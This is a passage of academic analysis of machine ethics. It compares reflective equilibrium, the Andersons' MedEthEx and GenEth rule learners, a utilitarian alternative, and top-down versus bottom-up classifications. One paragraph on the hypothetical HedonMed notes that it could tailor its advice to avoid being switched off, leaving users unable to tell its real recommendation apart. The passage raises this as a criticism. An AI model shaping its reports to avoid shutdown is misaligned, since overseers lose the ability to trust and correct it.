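*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes the method as a way to understand how developers align language models. The judgments are people's rankings of answers and hand-picked examples of good behaviour, after developers have filtered them for quality, consistency and bias. The principles are those in the developers' written constitution. The paper acknowledges that alignment only partly matches the method when developers treat the constitution as fixed.

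Principle extraction has the opposite gap. Inverse Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a choice was wrong. Movva and colleagues came closer to Rawls's method. After their program found a preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena, they reversed the choices that had penalised refusals most strongly, because those choices conflicted with a principle they already held. Developers could make this routine by reading the extracted principles and sending the choices behind any they reject back for review.

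*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) also describes the comparison with Rawls as useful, but warns against treating training as reflective equilibrium. Optimisation searches for the best way to meet an objective that somebody has already specified, whereas Rawls's method requires people to revise the principles and judgments themselves. The warning also applies to the model by Beisbart and colleagues, which maximises a fixed score.

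The 2026 paper also uses Rawls's idea of ranking principles so that a lower one applies only after the higher ones are fully satisfied. The Andersons would object that this makes the top principle absolute, the same objection they made to Asimov's laws.

### The objection from coherence

Judgments can fit together perfectly and still be prejudiced. Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Peter Singer thinks that many intuitions about cases are emotional responses left over from our evolutionary past, and that a moral theory should not have to accommodate them.

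MedEthEx's cases illustrate the problem. Suppose a more paternalistic ethicist agrees with three of the verdicts but says that the doctor should also try again when the religious patient refuses the antibiotic. Running the learner's procedure by hand on these verdicts produces a rule under which the doctor tries again whenever any harm or a large benefit is at stake, no matter how autonomous the refusal is. This rule gives exactly one answer in each of the 18 cases, and it is shorter than the published rule because only five of its conditions exclude anything, compared with eight, so neither consistency nor simplicity counts against the paternalist's verdicts.

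Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that no method of justification can turn arbitrary judgments into sensible ones. They think we can reasonably ask only that the method help people find judgments that are unjustified by their own standards. Background theories can help with this. After a run of heads, many people feel sure that a coin is due to land tails, but those who accept probability theory have a reason to give up that feeling. Psychological findings can do the same in ethics. A team that knows the order of cases can affect verdicts can ask its ethicists to judge the same cases again in a different order and withdraw any verdict that changes.

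In the antibiotic case, the relevant theory would explain why patients have authority over their own treatment. Anderson and colleagues give one such reason, that people should control what happens to their own bodies. To support the published rule, though, the theory needs independent backing. The philosopher Norman Daniels requires background theories to rest on different judgments from the ones they are supposed to support. Judgments about consent to surgery or medical experiments would meet this condition, but the antibiotic verdict would not.

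Beisbart and Brun also deny that coherence is enough. They hold that some judgments must have credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. They assume it can be shown that coherence raises weak credibility far enough to justify a belief, but this has not yet been done.

Critics suspect that a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is nearly empty. Thomas Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that the method does forbid treating any class of judgments as justified in advance. MedEthEx's learner does treat one class specially, since the verdicts it receives always prevail over the principle.

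The Andersons' main protection against bias is the consensus requirement, which applies before any learning starts. Folke Tersman's argument supports it. As Brun and colleagues summarise that argument, you should not count your judgment as considered if someone equally competent disagrees with it. Tersman admits the drawback that with fewer judgments, several sets of principles are more likely to fit them equally well. MedEthEx has this problem in the two cases that its four verdicts leave open. Consensus also doesn't protect against a bias that all the judges share. If every ethicist had been a paternalist, the antibiotic case would have passed the consensus test with the opposite verdict.

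## How much is learned and how much is built in

The ethics in the Andersons' programs is partly built in and partly learned from cases, and for MedEthEx it is possible to estimate the proportions. The programs started with Ross's theory, so a critic could say that they find no ethics in the cases, which only fill in some numbers. A defender could reply that every threshold in the rule comes from a verdict.

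### What the designers fix before the first case

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties and scales, while GenEth starts with neither. The two programs otherwise use much the same format, and the format has ethical consequences.

| Fixed in advance | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Actions differ ethically only in how far they satisfy or violate duties, and duties can compete | A moral difference between two actions with the same duty values |
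| The program compares two actions at a time | The verdicts "both are wrong" and "either will do" |
| Each duty has one direction | A feature that counts for one action and against another |
| Duty values are whole numbers | Finer differences, unless the ethicist widens the scale |
| Clauses contain only minimums | A rule under which doing better on a duty makes an action worse |
| The program prefers rules with few conditions | Nothing permanently, since a new case can override the preference |

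Anderson and Anderson (2015) present comparing actions as a strength. A robot that looks for the best action may help someone, whereas one that only checks whether an action is acceptable may do no more than avoid wrongdoing. The drawback is that a robot with two bad options will take the less bad one, because no clause can rule out both. Its designers would have to add another option, such as calling a person.

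Clauses restricted to minimums can still express any rule that respects dominance, because each approved case could have its own clause. They can even express the fixed ranking of duties that the Andersons reject. If one duty always comes before another, the first action is preferable when Δtop ≥ 1, or when Δtop ≥ 0 and Δlower ≥ 1.

### What the cases settle

In MedEthEx, the cases determine only the minimums. In GenEth, they also determine the direction of each duty, and they can require the ethicist to widen a scale or add a feature.

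The MedEthEx dilemma has 18 cases with two possible answers each, which makes 262,144 possible sets of verdicts. Dominance requires the doctor to accept a patient's refusal of treatment when no harm or benefit is at stake. It also requires that if trying again to change the patient's mind is right in one case, it stays right when more is at stake or the refusal is less autonomous. Only 155 sets meet both requirements.

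| Stage | Sets of verdicts still possible |
|---|---|
| No assumptions | 262,144 |
| The published scales and dominance | 155 |
| The four training verdicts | 3 |
| The preference for few conditions | 1 |

Narrowing 262,144 possibilities to one takes 18 halvings. The scales and dominance account for nearly 11 of these, the preference for few conditions for about one and a half, and the four verdicts for nearly 6, so about a third of the narrowing came from the cases. Without dominance, the four verdicts could have provided only four halvings, because each would have settled only its own case.

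This count understates what the designers built in, because it leaves out their choice of the three duties and the two actions. But it also shows that the verdicts mattered. The 155 sets include one in which the doctor always accepts the refusal and one in which the doctor tries again whenever anything is at stake, and Ross's theory does not determine which is right.

### Is the format neutral?

The Andersons say that GenEth minimises bias because it is committed only to a way of representing dilemmas. But the 2015 paper that makes this claim also lists a foundation in ethical theory among the method's requirements. In it, they adopt Ross's approach and reject theories with a single absolute duty because these "have been shown to have exceptions". In their 2014 paper on GenEth, they criticise some rival logic-based systems for not adhering to any particular ethical theory.

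These statements are compatible if Ross's theory motivated the format but the program does not enforce the theory, which is mostly the case. If an ethicist's cases needed only one duty, GenEth would learn a rule with one duty. But the format does not suit every theory. Kant's test, for example, is whether you could will that everyone act on the same principle, which is not a matter of degree. An ethicist could enter "passes Kant's test" as a feature, but the program would then learn only that passing is better than failing.

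### The utilitarian objection

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), the ethicists Lucas and Comstock argue that the Andersons beg the question against utilitarianism. The Andersons had recommended Ross's approach because it allows for "needed exceptions" to single-principle theories. Lucas and Comstock reply that it is an open question whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified, and that a theory has to answer this question and cannot treat those exceptions as data.

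They defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. "Satisficing" means settling for a good enough result instead of the best one. Roughly, they define an action as good enough if it makes some people happier and nobody less happy. They imagine a program called HedonMed that finds all the good enough actions and performs any one of them. When it lacks time or information, it falls back on rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties.

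The disagreement is narrow. Lucas and Comstock object that the Andersons' learners have to fit every verdict they receive, whereas HedonMed could eventually conclude that an intuition was wrong. They admit that HedonMed, like the Andersons' EthEl, would start from experts' intuitions, and they ask where else anyone could begin. They also agree that machines should follow Ross's duties for now, because their own proposal needs technology that did not exist when they wrote.

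That is a fair criticism, but HedonMed's way of overruling intuitions has its own problem. If it predicted that people would find a decision so inhumane that they would switch HedonMed off, it would have a decisive reason not to give that decision. Its users could not tell whether its advice was what the theory recommended or what HedonMed predicted they would tolerate.

### What GenEth would learn from a utilitarian

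One way to test the charge of bias is to imagine a utilitarian entering the cases. Suppose the only feature is net good, and the better action in the first case does one unit more good than the other. GenEth raises the minimum from its lowest value until it excludes the reversed case, whose differential is −1. The rule is then

Δnet good ≥ 0

so an action is preferable if it does at least as much good as the alternative, and two actions that do equal good are tied. That is act utilitarianism in a single condition. JEREMY's totals would serve as the feature if someone multiplied them by ten to make them whole numbers. However, the ethicist would have done all the adding beforehand, and the cases would have taught GenEth only that more is better.

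A more interesting test keeps MedEthEx's three duties. Lucas and Comstock regard a patient's autonomy as one of several goods that make up the patient's welfare. A utilitarian who shares this view could add up the three duty values for each action and prefer the action with the higher total. The table gives the total for trying again minus the total for accepting the refusal, so a positive number favors trying again.

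| Harm at stake | Not fully autonomous: no benefit | Not fully autonomous: some benefit | Not fully autonomous: large benefit | Fully autonomous: no benefit | Fully autonomous: some benefit | Fully autonomous: large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Some | 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Severe | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Two cases are ties, which GenEth has no way to record. Five clauses reproduce the other 16 verdicts, and no rule made of minimums can do it with fewer:

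- Δharm ≥ 3
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ 1 and Δbenefit ≥ 1
- Δharm ≥ −3, Δbenefit ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

Under this rule, the doctor should try again if severe harm, a large benefit, or both some harm and some benefit are at stake, however autonomous the refusal is, and should otherwise accept the refusal. This differs from MedEthEx's rule in seven cases. Six are fully autonomous refusals. The seventh is one of the two ties, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and some harm but no benefit is at stake. MedEthEx's rule recommends trying again in that case. Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to override a patient's autonomy only rarely, and report that it agrees with the Andersons' robot about medication reminders. On these scales, though, HedonMed would override six of the nine kinds of fully autonomous refusal.

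So the format can represent a utilitarian's verdicts, and the built-in parts do not force a result that Ross would like. MedEthEx's own verdicts are also compatible with utilitarianism. Weighted addition gives all 18 of them if a fully autonomous refusal has a high enough value, so a utilitarian who thought that control over one's own body contributed that much to welfare could accept the Andersons' rule.

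The format does make utilitarianism look complicated. Nothing in the five clauses shows that the differentials were added. GenEth would need four clauses for two duties, and at least 20 for three, to prefer the higher total for every possible set of differentials. (With three duties, 60 sets of differentials have a total of exactly 1, and a clause that admits no negative total can cover at most three of them.) When the cases leave a gap, a program that favors few conditions is therefore unlikely to fill it by adding the differentials. This biases GenEth against utilitarian rules, and the Andersons do not mention it.

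GenEth cannot represent the satisficing version. Suppose one pair of actions would change a patient's welfare by 3 and 1, and another pair by 1 and −1. A satisficer says that either action is acceptable in the first pair, but only the better one is in the second. The differential is 2 for both pairs, so GenEth cannot distinguish them. If the satisficer entered only the second kind of case, the program would learn to prefer more welfare even when both actions were good enough. The ethicist could add "good enough" as a feature, but would then be supplying the theory's answer in every case.

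### Top-down, bottom-up or hybrid?

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) is the source of the usual labels: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A hybrid approach combines a theory that people supply with learning from cases or experience.

Researchers disagree about whether the Andersons' programs are hybrid or bottom-up. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classified 48 systems and counted MedEthEx and GenEth as hybrids. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, call GenEth bottom-up because it learns from ethicists' decisions. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) also lists GenEth as bottom-up, along with EthEl, MedEthEx and Guarini's neural network.

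Part of the disagreement is about what a hybrid is. For Chaput and colleagues, an existing ethical framework guides and limits the learning. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) defines a hybrid as a system in which people impose the rules and the machine observes the context in which to apply them. MedEthEx fits the first definition quite well, since Ross's duties limit what it can learn, but it does not fit the second, because nobody imposed its rule and a doctor supplies the context.

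The table uses the broad sense, in which a hybrid takes a substantial part of its ethics from each source.

| System | What people supply | What cases supply | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEREMY | The whole theory | Nothing | Top-down |
| MedEthEx, and EthEl, which uses its rule | Duties, directions and scales | Minimums | Hybrid, nearer top-down |
| GenEth | The format, and features as they enter cases | Directions, minimums and the need for some features | Hybrid, nearer bottom-up |
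| METHAD | Concepts and the connections between them | 54 weights | Hybrid |
| The customer-service rules learned by XHAIL | The clear parts of a company's code | The missing rules | Hybrid |
| Guarini's network | A fixed way of describing cases | The standards for judging them | Bottom-up |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | A request for short rules, and a trained language model | The principles | Bottom-up |

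*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* found no work that used ethical principles in a purely bottom-up way. This is unsurprising, since a system that starts with principles from ethical theory is already partly top-down.

### Does the label matter?

The label "bottom-up" can mislead, because it covers systems that differ in how easy they are to interpret. Chaput and colleagues consider bottom-up systems harder to interpret because an observer has to study the training data. That is true of Guarini's network, but GenEth's user can read the rule it learns, and the training set for its driving example contains only six short cases.

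Every learner needs some prior structure, so it is more useful to ask whether the designers have stated that structure and whether a case could overturn it. The Andersons state theirs, except for the tilt against adding, so a reader can list the parts of their format and object to any of them. This isn't possible for principle extraction, because its prior structure includes whatever the language model learned about ethics before it was given the first recorded choice.

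New cases can overturn only some parts of the built-in structure. A single verdict can widen a scale or override the preference for few conditions. If a feature changes direction between cases, the verdicts may fit no rule, which would reveal the change.

The comparison of two actions is built in, and no case can overturn it, because the format only lets an ethicist pick one of the two. An ethicist who thinks both are wrong has to pick one anyway or leave the case out, and the learned rule does not show that either happened.

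No single case can refute the assumption that duty values capture everything relevant, either, because the Andersons treat every counterexample as evidence of a missing feature or a scale that is too coarse. Only a long run of cases could count against it. If ethicists were still adding features after fifty cases about refused treatment, that would support the particularists. The Andersons do not say how many additions would change their minds.
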